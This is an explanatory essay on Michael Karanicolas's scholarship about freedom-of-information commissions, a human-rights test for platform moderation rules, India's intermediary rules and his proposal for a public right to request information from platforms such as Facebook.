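# Michael Karanicolas on AI Transparency, Accountability and Platform Regulation

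## Career and grounding in right-to-information law

Michael Karanicolas is a Canadian legal scholar who works on government transparency, online freedom of expression and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He is an associate professor at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, where he holds the James S. Palmer Chair in Public Policy and Law. He argues that organisations with power over the public, including governments and technology companies, should have to disclose how they use that power and should respect human-rights standards when they use it. He has proposed that social media companies test their content rules against the human-rights standard for limits on speech. "A FOIA for Facebook", named after the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), sets out his proposal for a public legal right to request information from those companies. He also wants controls on how governments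 use AI, which he has studied for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure. He came to these questions from the right to information, the public's legal right to obtain records that public bodies hold.

According to Dalhousie's Schulich School of Law, Karanicolas was previously senior legal officer at the Centre for Law and Democracy, a human-rights organisation in Halifax, from 2011 to 2017, Wikimedia Fellow at Yale's Information Society Project from 2019 to 2021, and executive director of the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy from 2021 to 2024. At Yale he led the Initiative on Intermediaries and Information (intermediaries are companies that carry other people's speech), according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page. Dalhousie University's page *Michael Karanicolas* describes a decade of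 advocacy before his academic career, much of it in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and North Africa.

UCLA's law and engineering schools founded the Institute for Technology, Law & Policy in 2020, and Karanicolas was its first executive director. It began with a five-year grant of $10.25 million from several organisations, including the Charles Koch Foundation, according to the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2020). The institute's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) describes its work under him. Engineers attached to the institute developed a way to detect claims that language models make up, and worked on watermarks to show that nobody had altered an image with AI. Karanicolas supervised two student researchers who studied how AI-made disinformation might target rural and minor elections that few journalists cover. The institute also won a National Science Foundation grant for machine-learning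 tools that assess privacy compliance. Karanicolas testified to California Senate subcommittees about government uses of AI, and the institute advised the US Copyright Office against giving copyright to purely AI-generated works.

Teaching at the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy also grew. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) records 300 engineering students in a new ethics course and 22 law graduates with a technology specialisation in spring 2025. By then Karanicolas had left for Dalhousie, and Julia Powles, a legal scholar from the University of Western Australia, succeeded him in July 2025.

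*Building the Plane While Flying It* (2022), Karanicolas's introduction to a special issue of the *UCLA Journal of Law & Technology*, observes that new technology disrupts most professions but is peculiarly difficult for law, which depends on precedent and continuity. An engineer can discard an obsolete method, but a judge facing a dispute over blockchain or algorithmic amplification has to work from principles of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. TSPA's *Governing the Digital Space* (2022) reports that the symposium that launched the issue took "freedom of the press" and the contract lawyer's "meeting of the minds" as examples of ideas under this strain. The introduction does not settle when an old principle can be stretched and when a legislature should write a new one. Its concern with adapting old law fits Karanicolas's own work, though. He tends to ask how an existing legal instrument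 could be made to work in a new setting, and the instrument he knows best is the access request.

### How a right-to-information law works

A right-to-information law presumes that anyone can obtain a record held by a public body unless the body can cite a legal ground for withholding it. Requesters normally need not give a reason. The right also has a basis in international law. In a brief on Indonesia's information law, the Centre for Law and Democracy (2015) argued that Indonesian authorities had to interpret domestic law, as far as reasonably possible, consistently with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the country. Kwoka (2025) notes in *Transparency Guardians* that the Inter-American and European human-rights courts and the UN Human Rights Committee have all affirmed the right. None of this obliges a state to set up any particular body to oversee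 refusals.

In *An Information Commission* (2024), Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University and Karanicolas's co-author on the subject, explains how requests for government records work in the United States. A requester sends an agency a reasonable description of the records. The agency has 20 business days to respond and must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions cover, among other things, classified defence and foreign-policy records, trade secrets, privileged internal documents, personal privacy and certain law-enforcement files. If an exemption covers only part of a document, the agency must release the rest. Agencies must also publish some categories of record without being asked, such as binding rules and staff manuals.

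An agency may still have to release a record that falls within an exception. Under a harm test, it must determine whether release would damage the interest that the exception protects. FOIA has a version of this test, which requires the agency to reasonably foresee such harm before withholding a record. A public-interest override goes further, requiring the agency to release a record despite the harm if the public interest in it outweighs that harm.

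Suppose a contractor gives a transport ministry a confidential report on a bridge. An exception for commercial information appears to cover it. If the contractor's methods are already public, release would do no harm, so the harm test is not met and the ministry releases the report. If competitors would learn something valuable, release would cause harm, and the ministry then considers the public interest override. If the report reveals cracks in the bridge, the ministry should release it despite that harm.

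FOIA has no general override of this kind. Its privacy exemption covers only "unwarranted" invasions, which allows some weighing of interests, but Kwoka cites two lawyers, Katie Townsend and Adam Marshall, who have argued for adding a public-interest balancing test.

The last step is the review of refusals. Holsen and Pasquier (2015), in *More Power to You?*, describe up to three stages: the agency reconsiders its decision, an outside oversight body hears an appeal, and a court takes the case. Countries combine these stages differently. In the United States, a requester appeals to another official in the same agency and, if that fails, sues in federal court. No outside body has the power to decide the dispute before it reaches court.

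### The case for an information commission

*Overseeing Oversight* (Karanicolas and Kwoka, 2022) examines that gap. Scholars had long documented FOIA's delays and unjustified refusals. Karanicolas and Kwoka attribute these problems to an institutional design in which agencies' refusals face no meaningful review except in the rare case that reaches a court. They consider later reforms, including a FOIA ombudsman's office, inadequate. After surveying laws abroad, they conclude that the strongest systems rely on an independent administrative body, such as an information commission, outside the executive branch that can order agencies to release records. They propose that Congress create such a body, which current US law does not require.

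The argument assumes that agencies left alone will withhold too much. Kwoka explains why in *Needed*, an essay for the journal *Democracy*. Officials can expect trouble for releasing a record that causes harm, but almost never for wrongly withholding one. FOIA allows sanctions against individual employees for egregious violations, but nobody has ever used the provision.

The courts are supposed to correct this, but few disputes seem to reach them. Kwoka reports that federal agencies processed 1,122,211 requests in fiscal year 2023 and granted 16 percent of them in full. Requesters filed 14,443 internal appeals, equal to a little over 1 percent of the requests processed. Lawsuits have averaged between 700 and 800 a year. A suit takes money, expertise and often years, which makes it a poor remedy for someone whose complaint is delay. Judges also tend to defer to agencies, although Congress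 told them to decide FOIA cases afresh. They rarely inspect the disputed records and usually deny plaintiffs the ordinary tools for obtaining evidence. A 2002 study found that agencies won FOIA cases far more often than other challenges to their decisions.

These numbers support the argument less directly than they seem to. An agency that did not grant a request in full did not necessarily refuse it wrongly. The requester may have received everything she wanted with a few names blacked out, or asked for records that never existed. The cost of litigation cannot explain why so few people use the internal appeal, which requires no lawyer. Some must be satisfied, while others presumably expect nothing from another official at the agency that refused them, which is Karanicolas and Kwoka's point, but the totals do not separate the two groups. The totals do establish that an agency official has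 almost no reason to fear a judge.

A commission improves requesters' chances by making review inexpensive and routine. Kwoka spent nine months studying Mexico's commission, INAI, and found that it resolved about 20,000 disputes a year, typically within 40 business days. Requesters did not need a lawyer, because the staff had a duty to work out the arguments a requester should have made. Requesters won at least in part more than three-quarters of the time. Unlike a court, INAI also ran a single website for requests to every level of government, sampled refusals that nobody had appealed, graded agencies on what they published, and could fine officials who ignored its orders.

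One INAI commissioner told Kwoka that he did not feel impartial, since he was partial "in favor of society". Kwoka sees this as a virtue because it offsets the agencies' own bias. But a high win rate before a body that leans towards requesters is weak evidence that the original refusals were unlawful, and an agency with a sound claim to secrecy might fairly object to such a judge. That objection is weaker where a court can still review the commission's orders.

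### Independence and the power to compel

Karanicolas and Kwoka ask for a body that is both independent and able to give orders. The RTI Rating's *By Indicator detail*, which scores the world's information laws, gives two points if commissioners have a protected appointment process and security of tenure, and a separate two points if their decisions are binding. Such a score may miss other gaps in independence. In its Indonesian brief, the Centre for Law and Democracy observed that the law protected the commissioners well but left their secretariat, which does the daily work, without independence.

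Some specialists doubt that the power to issue binding orders matters as much as its advocates think. Holsen and Pasquier compared oversight bodies in Scotland and India, which can bind agencies, with those in Germany and Switzerland, which can only recommend. They interviewed 37 people, including commissioners' staff, officials and requesters. Roughly the same share of appeals ended in disclosure in Scotland and Switzerland. A recommendation can be quicker and less adversarial, and agencies in Denmark nearly always accept the ombudsman's advice. In Canadian parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, Professor Paul Thomas warned that a commissioner who persuades an agency one week and gives it orders the next has changed the relationship. Persuasion was already producing compliance above 95 percent.

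The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada took the opposite view in *Strengthening oversight* (2015). Drawing on more than 10,000 investigations, the commissioner asked for the power to make orders. Orders build up precedents, so the same issues need not keep coming back. They also give the requester a final answer and shift the burden of going to court from the requester to the agency that wants to withhold information. Kwoka now counts Canada among 52 countries whose independent commissions can issue binding decisions, out of 90 whose laws provide for an appeal to an independent administrative body.

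The shift in burden seems the best answer to Holsen and Pasquier. Similar disclosure rates in Scotland and Switzerland show that persuasion can work where agencies are willing to listen. They are weak evidence about unwilling agencies, and FOIA's critics describe agencies that miss statutory deadlines by years. The US federal ombudsman's office offers only voluntary mediation, and it sits inside the National Archives without the protections of an independent agency. Either limitation could explain its weakness, so its record cannot show that binding orders are what the American system lacks.

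### The abolition of Mexico's commission

Mexico's information commission, INAI, had the design that Karanicolas and Kwoka recommend, with constitutional protection for its independence and a full set of enforcement powers. Kwoka calls it arguably the most celebrated information commission in the world and presents her study of it as a proof of concept for the United States. In 2021 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador issued a decree that classed certain infrastructure projects, including his Tren Maya railway, as matters of national security. INAI sued and won in the Supreme Court. López Obrador called the commission "useless". In November 2024 the government of his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, backed constitutional reforms that eliminated INAI and moved some of its functions into an executive agency. Sheinbaum argued that INAI and similar bodies were expensive, unnecessary and sometimes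 corrupt.

Kwoka sees the attack as partly a sign of success, since a commission that never obstructed a president would not be worth abolishing. The Tren Maya case makes that plausible, but the argument is a weak defence of the model because it would count both a commission's survival and its destruction in the model's favour. It is safer to treat INAI's caseload and speed as evidence that an independent body with binding powers can make an information law work. Its abolition is evidence that constitutional status will not save such a body from a government with the votes to amend the constitution, and that using the power to compel can provoke an attack on the body's independence. *Overseeing Oversight* examines what makes oversight effective, which is a separate question from what makes it last.

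A federal commission in the United States would start from a weaker position because it would rest on an ordinary statute, which a later Congress and president could repeal. Kwoka acknowledged in 2024 that the legal protections for independent agencies were uncertain, though she thought careful design could shield a commission well enough. The American states offer a more modest precedent. According to the Sunshine United Network's *Enforcement*, Connecticut's Freedom of Information Commission was the first independent commission with power to force agencies to release records, and dozens of countries have since copied it. A Pennsylvania office usually decides appeals within 30 days, and in Ohio a requester can bring a complaint to the state's Court of Claims for $25.

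## Testing platform rules against freedom of expression

Human-rights law binds states but generally not the companies whose terms of service decide much of what people may say online. Karanicolas (2020) proposes in *Squaring the Circle Between Freedom of Expression and Platform Law* that companies test their rules by the standard that human-rights law sets for state censorship. "Platform law" is his term for the rules that platforms write and enforce on their users' speech.

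Platform law developed with little outside control. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded companies from liability for what their users said, so they could grow very large without policing users closely. Their early rules followed American ideas of free speech. In 2006 and 2007, requests from Thailand and Turkey forced YouTube to decide how to deal with governments that held quite different ideas. Companies have since had to take sides in disputes between states. In 2019, Facebook began deleting accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard the day after the United States designated the Guard a terrorist organisation.

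### How governments use private rules

Many platform rules are vague, which makes them useful to governments. An official with no legal power to ban a post can report it to the company as a breach of its terms of service. Several European states have set up units to do this. The European Union's Internet Referral Unit reported in 2017 that 92 percent of its requests to remove "terrorist content" succeeded. It said its referrals were not enforceable acts, because the company made the final decision. The high success rate may reflect pressure on companies, or the unit may have chosen posts that plainly broke the rules, but no court reviews those choices.

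In *Privatizing Censorship* (2019), a post on the law blog Balkinization, Karanicolas calls this practice "laundering" state restrictions through companies. His example is South Korea, where the president appoints the members of the Korea Communications Standards Commission. The commission sends platforms removal requests that are formally non-binding, but the platforms have such weak protection from liability that they always comply. Because the removal is technically the platform's own act, the user has no right to a warning or an appeal.

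Governments also press companies to change their rules wholesale, a tactic known as jawboning. Senior officials complain about a type of content and threaten costly laws unless companies deal with it. A company may prefer writing its own policy to waiting for a binding law. Karanicolas objects that this leaves no statute to challenge in court, and that voters cannot easily tell who is responsible for the change. In 2019 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, promised "meaningful financial consequences" for platforms that failed to act against misinformation, although international standards generally rule out laws against false news.

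### The three-part test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

1. The restriction must be set by law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, explained in 2011 that the law must be public, must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and must limit officials' discretion.
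2. It must serve a legitimate aim. The covenant lists the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. The state has to choose the least intrusive measure that would achieve the aim, and to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

These conditions apply to governments. If an oil company hires thugs to attack environmental campaigners, human-rights law treats the attack chiefly as the state's failure to protect them. The legal scholar Molly Land has argued that Article 19 was originally intended to cover private interference with speech too. Karanicolas finds her argument convincing but concedes that the case law did not adopt this reading. He therefore offers the test as a standard for companies to adopt, without claiming that the covenant already binds them.

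Some companies had moved in this direction by 2020. In the bylaws for its Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews moderation decisions, Facebook promised to carry out the board's rulings in a way "guided by relevant human rights principles". That promise depends on the company's willingness to keep it. Lamensch (2024), in *Digital Authoritarianism*, also sees human-rights law as a possible framework for online speech but notes that few mechanisms exist to enforce it.

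### Adapting the test to a company

The first condition is the easiest to apply to platforms. A platform has no legislature, so Karanicolas takes "law" to mean rules that users can find, understand and predict. He criticises a Twitter rule that promised action against "excessively aggressive insults that target an individual" but not against every insulting term. Users could not tell from it which insults would lose them their accounts. He wants platforms to define forbidden speech clearly and state the range of penalties. Users also need the rules in a language they can read. In 2019, Facebook operated in 111 languages but published its content standards in 41. Platforms should be equally clear about appeals and about how they promote or suppress posts without deleting them. He also argues that the public should be able to request information about moderation, an idea he developed in "A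 FOIA for Facebook".

The second condition is harder to apply, because companies have aims that a state may not pursue. A sports forum can delete every post that is not about sport. YouTube could put all its videos behind a subscription, which would restrict the flow of information but be an ordinary business decision. Companies also have speech rights. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes moderation as the way companies express their preferences. Citron and Penney (2024) note that the US Supreme Court treated moderation as speech in Moody v. NetChoice. Karanicolas accepts most of this. He drops the covenant's closed list of aims and lets companies choose their own, but a company must state its aim, apply its rule consistently with that aim and not discriminate. A platform that allows pictures of heterosexual couples kissing could not remove similar pictures of gay couples.

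The speech-rights objection would be a serious obstacle to a statute that required companies to apply the test, but it is much weaker against Karanicolas's proposal that companies apply the test to themselves.

Karanicolas most changes the third condition, necessity, which normally carries a presumption that less interference is better. A large platform has to interfere with speech, because it must block spam and malware, and ranking posts favours some speakers over others. He compares this with broadcasting. A state that allocates radio frequencies has to turn some applicants away, so human-rights lawyers examine whether the licensing system as a whole is fair and serves the public, rather than treating each refusal as a violation. He would judge moderation in the same way, by weighing its benefits for expression against its harms.

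The analogy is imperfect because a licensing authority has a public duty and hands out a physically scarce resource, while a platform ranks posts partly to sell advertising. This difference does not affect Karanicolas's narrower point that a platform would not be a better place for speech if it removed nothing, and that the number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how well it respects expression.

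### One rule under all three conditions

Twitter's rule on insults can illustrate the test, which *Squaring the Circle* does not apply in full to any single rule. As written, the rule fails the first condition. Suppose Twitter replaces it with a ban on directing any slur from a published list at another user, with deletion for a first offence and suspension for a third. The company says it aims to let people take part without being driven off by abuse. That aim satisfies the second condition as long as moderators protect every group equally.

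Suppose a filter deletes 1,000 such posts a day as users upload them. In this invented example, 800 are abuse and 200 come from people quoting insults they received. If a government imposed the filter, it would resemble censorship before publication, which human-rights standards generally reject. For a company, the 800 deletions count as a benefit to expression, because they may keep the targets of abuse in the conversation. The other 200 count as a harm, because they silence some of the people the rule should protect. If human reviewers could save most of those 200 posts with only a short delay, the filter would fail the third condition unless the company used them.

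Karanicolas suggests safeguards of this kind for hate speech and "terrorist speech": human confirmation, random audits, or limiting automatic removal to material that people have already identified as prohibited. He asks for fewer safeguards on filters for malware or known images of child abuse because these filters make fewer mistakes. His assessment of the software dates from 2020, and language models have since become far better at interpreting context. Better software would reduce the 200 wrongful deletions and weaken the case for human review. His method allows for this, since he expects the balance to shift over time.

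The example also exposes a weakness in the test. A company that wanted a bland forum for its advertisers could ban all political discussion, publish the ban in every language and enforce it evenly. The ban would meet the test's first two conditions. Only the third could rule it out, and Karanicolas does not say how to weigh advertisers' comfort against political debate. His version of the test therefore limits how a company moderates much more than what it may forbid. He seems content with that. He does not think the standards exist to settle who is "right", and he wants platforms to share a method but reach their own results, so that a post Facebook rejects can still appear on Reddit. Douek (2020) discusses the opposite pull, towards platforms that cooperate and share consistent policies.

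Human-rights standards may still be too vague for a company that handles millions of posts. The same sentence can be hate speech in Myanmar and lawful in Canada, because ethnic tension makes violence more likely in Myanmar. A moderator with a few seconds per post cannot investigate the local context. Karanicolas responds partly that the test applies to the moderation system rather than to each post. Case law also settles some recurring problems. For example, hate speech requires an intention to stir up hatred, and this requirement protects a journalist who reprints a racist remark to expose it. A platform can write that exception into its rules, but someone still has to judge what the poster intended.

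### India's 2021 rules

Karanicolas designed the adapted test for decisions that companies make independently, and he does not claim that it solves the problem of state pressure. In *Authoritarianism as a Service* (2022) he turned to India, where he thought the government had written such pressure into law. He argues that the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of 2021 turn private moderation into "a cudgel to target government critics" outside the usual constitutional checks. He thought no comparable democracy had gone nearly as far.

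Indian law protects platforms from liability for what users post only if they comply with the rules, as PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* explains. This gives the government leverage over platforms. One condition is that a platform's user agreement must list categories of content that users may not share, so the state decides part of the terms of service. Another was that the platform take down content within 36 hours of a court or government order. Both duties date from 2011, although the 2021 rules changed the categories of banned content.

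The heavier added duties apply to large platforms, which India defines as those with more than 5 million registered users. According to EFF, a US digital-rights group, each must appoint a resident contact for the police and a chief compliance officer who lives in India and is personally liable if the company breaks the rules. EFF warns that companies will struggle to resist arbitrary orders when their staff face prosecution. *Regulation or Repression* (Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra, 2024) also describes government pressure on platforms and their local employees. Messaging services must also be able to trace the "first originator" of a message. According to Lawfare, a court or an authorised official can demand this for certain serious offences, including those against national security.

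Germany's Network Enforcement Act also gave companies only 24 hours to remove obviously illegal material, so short deadlines alone would not set India apart. The personal liability of local staff supports Karanicolas's comparison better, but other parts of the rules weaken it. EFF welcomed the duty on large platforms to tell users when they remove a post, explain the decision and offer an appeal, much as his first condition would require.

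The rules are themselves a state restriction on speech, so the original three-part test applies to them in full. Opinio Juris' *India's IT Rules, 2021* (2021) argues that they fail the first condition because they give the government too much discretion over which platforms carry the heavier duties. The government could exempt a friendly company, such as the Indian network Koo, from these duties and impose them on one that refused to silence critics.

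### Courts and amendments since 2021

Indian courts have not settled whether the rules are valid. In May 2022 the Supreme Court told the High Courts to stop hearing pending challenges, according to Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*. The government then extended the rules. A 2022 amendment created appeal committees, led by government appointees, that can overrule a platform's moderation decisions. A 2023 amendment provided for a state fact-checking unit to identify false statements about the central government's business. Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about the unit, and a third ruled against it in September 2024.

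The main dispute now concerns takedown notices. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which officials may issue only on specified grounds, from notices of unlawful content under section 79. The government sends section 79 notices through a portal called Sahyog, and a platform that ignores one risks losing its immunity. X, formerly Twitter, argued that officials may order blocking only under section 69A, with its procedural safeguards. This argument resembles Karanicolas's complaint about governments that avoid the limits on their own power. The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's case in September 2025, and X appealed. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court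 stayed that appeal and three other cases while it considered taking them over.

Officials have continued to use the notices. Singh describes takedowns in 2026 of posts by journalists, activists and political parties in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*. An amendment that year cut the compliance deadline from 36 hours to three. SFLC.in's *The Regulatory Pincer Choking Digital Expression* argues that this rules out meaningful human legal review and will lead platforms to connect government portals directly to automated removal. In late March the government proposed further changes, which Lakra (2026) criticises in *Further on the Road to Control* as extending executive control over speech.

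The 2021 rules do not require anyone to tell users about a government takedown order, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026), so the notice that EFF welcomed does not cover removals ordered by the state. In October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court held that users must receive a copy of such orders. The court read this duty into the rules as a matter of natural justice, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. The case concerned a police notice to Meta about the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network. Mehta's *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* reports that the court found the officer lacked the authority to issue the notice, and that it ordered the page restored within 24 hours.

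The case is evidence that courts can review some removals made through platforms, although Karanicolas feared that such removals would escape review entirely. It also supports his concern about secrecy, because a user who never learns of an order cannot challenge it. Other High Courts need not follow the ruling, and a platform with three hours to comply will usually have removed the post before its author can reach a judge.

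## A right to request information from platforms

In *A FOIA for Facebook*, Karanicolas (2021) proposes letting the public request information that platforms do not publish. He borrows the request procedure from right-to-information law and wants platforms to treat their information as "open by default". Companies choose which moderation figures to publish, and a user who learns why her post was removed still cannot tell how often the platform makes the same mistake.

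Karanicolas observes that platforms have begun to take responsibility for whether the content they host and promote is true, and he thinks this justifies holding them to a standard of openness close to a government's. Reports that platforms write about themselves cannot meet that standard, because companies want to manage their image and because people who study different problems need different information. In his view, platforms therefore need a procedure for answering requests from the public and a "quasi-independent" Facebook Transparency Board to oversee disclosure decisions, much as an information commission does, and to promote openness more generally.

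The scheme is best read as one for companies to adopt voluntarily. As models for platforms, Karanicolas offers private organisations with public functions that already have disclosure policies. US law gives the public no general right to request a platform's records. Congress could create one, but a statute would face constitutional objections that a voluntary policy avoids.

### Fact-checking as a public function

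Facebook's conduct around the 2020 US election supports the claim about truth. Tech Policy Press' *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent* describes a study of all the content that spread on Facebook during the election. Emergency measures, including a "virality circuit breaker" that slowed the spread of posts, seem to have substantially reduced the circulation of content that fact-checkers had rated false. Fact-checkers at outside organisations rated the claims, but Facebook decided what happened to a post after a bad rating.

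In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. Users write corrections to posts, and a note appears if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note does not reduce the post's distribution.

If a platform owes the public openness because it judges truth, Meta shed much of that duty when it changed its policy, even though it still removes and ranks posts and designed the system that selects the notes. A duty that depends on fact-checking also gives companies a reason to do less of it.

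Karanicolas could avoid this problem by relying on a platform's power over what people see. He had used a broader argument in a draft report for the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The draft, which ICANN (2016) posted for discussion, extends the right to information to private bodies that serve a fundamentally public purpose, such as privatised water companies. Facebook fits this description imperfectly, because no government gave it a public service to run and users can leave it more easily than households can leave their water supplier.

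Newspapers pose a further difficulty, since editors judge truth every day and readers have no right to see the newsroom's files. Karanicolas's best answer would be that an editor chooses what the paper publishes, while Facebook governs the speech of billions of other people. That answer is plausible, but it makes Facebook's reach the reason for openness, so fact-checking adds little to the case for it.

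### What companies choose to report

His criticism of self-reporting has held up better. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) observes that platforms often have little incentive to share data, especially when the findings may make them look bad. According to an article from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022), Facebook spent years blocking transparency research by ProPublica, the Markup, New York University and others.

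In its 2025 announcement, Meta volunteered that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The admission was useful, but Meta did not break the figure down by rule or language.

Even an accurate figure can mislead. The hypothetical insult filter from the previous section deletes 1,000 posts a day, 200 of them wrongly. If it scans a million posts a day, one in five of its deletions is a mistake, but it wrongly deletes only about one in 5,000 permitted posts. A company that selects its own statistics can truthfully publish the one-in-5,000 figure, though a user whose post was deleted would want the one-in-five figure.

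Better reports might solve part of this problem without a request procedure. In *Operational Reporting By Online Services*, Lai, Shiffman and Wanless (2023) drew on 98 proposals to build a framework with eight categories of reporting. They want researchers, policymakers and civil-society groups to agree on which information would be most useful and feasible to provide. One standard report costs far less than thousands of individual replies, but it covers only questions that somebody foresaw. A platform could publish standard reports and also respond to requests, as agencies do under FOIA.

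### ICANN's disclosure policy

Karanicolas's main precedent is ICANN's Documentary Information Disclosure Policy, which lets anyone request the organisation's documents. He knew the policy's weaknesses from working on a review of ICANN's openness. ICANN's *Transparency* lists him as co-rapporteur of the review group, and he wrote the section on the policy in the 2016 draft.

ICANN promised to answer "reasonable" requests "to the extent feasible" within 30 days, but it could extend the deadline indefinitely. It could withhold anything related "in any way" to the internet's security and stability, which Karanicolas thought would cover even a security gap that ICANN had already fixed. It could also withhold commercial information it had not published, although people have little reason to request published information. Even if none of the policy's 12 grounds for refusal applied, ICANN could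 refuse when it judged that disclosure would do more harm than good. Karanicolas wanted ICANN to apply a harm test to every exception and to treat the public interest only as a reason for release.

ICANN fully answered few requests under these rules. Baruah (2015), in *Peering behind the veil of ICANN's DIDP (II)*, counted 91 requests, of which ICANN answered 11 fully, 47 partly and 33 not at all. The Centre for Internet and Society, the Indian research group that published her count, later scored 28 of its own requests and judged that ICANN had fully answered 14 percent.

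Both counts come from a critic that often filed requests itself. ICANNWiki reports that George Sadowsky, then an ICANN board member, found discrepancies between Baruah's count and the staff's. A partial answer may also have given the requester what she needed, for example by linking to a published document. Even so, one would expect such counts from exceptions as broad as those Karanicolas criticised.

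ICANN's board did not approve a revised policy until January 2023, so when Karanicolas held the policy up as a model in 2021, the version he had criticised was still in force. His example was stronger evidence that a private organisation can run a request procedure than that it will run one well. ICANN's *Work Stream 2* now marks all 21 recommendations on the policy as complete, including the removal of the power to refuse requests without a listed ground, though this is ICANN's assessment of its own work. According to ICANNWiki, critics of the proposed revision had complained that it would make unexplained refusals easier.

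ICANN has received few requests under the revised policy. Its *DIDP Requests and Responses* lists 33 requests in 2015, four in 2025 and five in 2026 up to 1 April. The decline began before the revision, and lawyers for companies in the domain-name business filed many of the earlier requests. With so few requests a year, ICANN's experience provides almost no evidence of what a similar system would cost Facebook.

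ICANN also had a motive that Facebook lacks. It makes policy with outside businesses, governments and civil society groups, which cannot take part properly without information about the organisation. Tech Policy Press' *The World's Growing Information Black Box* argues that platforms see independent data access as a cost with little benefit to them.

### One request, from filing to appeal

Karanicolas's 2021 proposal includes a request procedure and a board. An editor in Myanmar, for example, could use the procedure to ask Facebook for the error rate of its Burmese hate-speech classifier, the software that sorts permitted posts from prohibited ones. The proposal leaves some details open, and his work at ICANN is the best guide to how he might fill them in.

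The editor would only have to identify the information and say where to send it. A dedicated employee would help her specify whether she wanted the share of deletions that were mistakes or the share of permitted posts that the classifier deleted. Facebook would have 30 days to respond and could extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days.

Facebook might reply that it has the underlying data but no document containing the rate. ICANN gave a similar reason for refusing the Centre for Internet and Society's request for raw figures on travel spending, although it later agreed to create a document about domain-name revenue. Karanicolas's draft would have let staff create a new document from existing information if this did not take unreasonably long. Another member of the group questioned the idea in the margin, and the final recommendations omitted it. Without such a duty, Facebook could defeat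 many requests for statistics by never writing the results down.

Suppose Facebook finds an internal audit that contains the error rate, the test posts, and the score at which the classifier deletes a post. Under the process that ICANN (2023) adopted, staff would first check whether the audit was already public, then look for grounds to withhold it, and then weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. Facebook could black out the test posts to protect their authors, and the deletion score to keep people from using it to evade the classifier, but neither reason would justify withholding the overall error rate.

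Facebook might call the rate a trade secret. The comparison with ICANN is weak here, because ICANN has no competitors in the ordinary sense. The member who annotated the 2016 draft doubted that ICANN had "commercial interests" to protect. The legal scholar Haochen Sun considers trade-secret protection a major obstacle to making social media algorithms transparent, and proposes a right to know that would require proportionate disclosure.

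ICANN's current wording, which protects information whose release would materially harm its business interests, supports the same conclusion. An average error rate might embarrass Facebook, but it probably wouldn't let a competitor copy the classifier. Even if Facebook showed some commercial harm, there would still be a strong public interest in disclosure in Myanmar, where posts on Facebook contributed to violence against the Rohingya minority.

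If Facebook refused, the editor would appeal to the Transparency Board. At ICANN, a requester can ask the organisation to reconsider, complain to its ombudsman or start an independent review. The CircleID opinion article *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* puts the legal fees for an independent review in the millions of dollars. An appeal to Facebook's board would have to cost much less. The board should also read the audit and decide the matter from scratch, as Karanicolas wanted ICANN's reviewers to do.

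If the board ordered release and Facebook still refused, the editor would have no obvious claim in court under a purely voluntary scheme. Facebook's existing Oversight Board has already had trouble obtaining information. In 2021 it was looking into whether Facebook had been "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, according to Axios' *Oversight Board calls for more Facebook transparency* (2021). Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* describes later difficulties and notes that regulators have legal powers the Oversight Board lacks.

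Karanicolas and Kwoka want a federal information commission to have full independence and binding powers. A quasi-independent board that relied on Facebook's consent would lack both.

### Privacy, cost and abusive requests

When everyone has the same right to request information, a platform can safely release less of it. Facebook could not give the editor private messages on condition that she keep them secure, because anyone else would be entitled to the same records. Harper (2022) raised the privacy problem before a US Senate subcommittee in *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure*. The problem is serious for records about individuals but much less so for staff manuals, audit methods and total error rates. A public right of request is therefore better suited to learning how a company moderates than to learning what particular people see and do.

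The cost of answering requests is a harder objection to dismiss. The member who annotated the ICANN draft imagined a doctoral student asking for every document related to any ICANN policy process, and wondered who would pay for the search. Karanicolas's draft let ICANN reject abusive or excessive requests only with its ombudsman's consent. The final version requires the ombudsman or a complaints officer to review each such rejection. The Centre for Internet and Society suggested negotiating a narrower request, allowing more time or charging for expenses.

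These measures work for one demanding student, but Facebook would also have to prepare for organised campaigns and for rivals seeking commercial information. It could answer identical requests once and publish the reply. Reviewing thousands of different requests would still need a large staff, and US agencies fall behind on theirs even with public funding.

### What a US law could compel

A statute would solve the enforcement problem but raise a First Amendment one, because the amendment limits the government's power to make private parties speak. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate content and required them to explain individual removals. The majority treated moderation as speech. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications, and it told those courts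 to ask whether requiring explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression.

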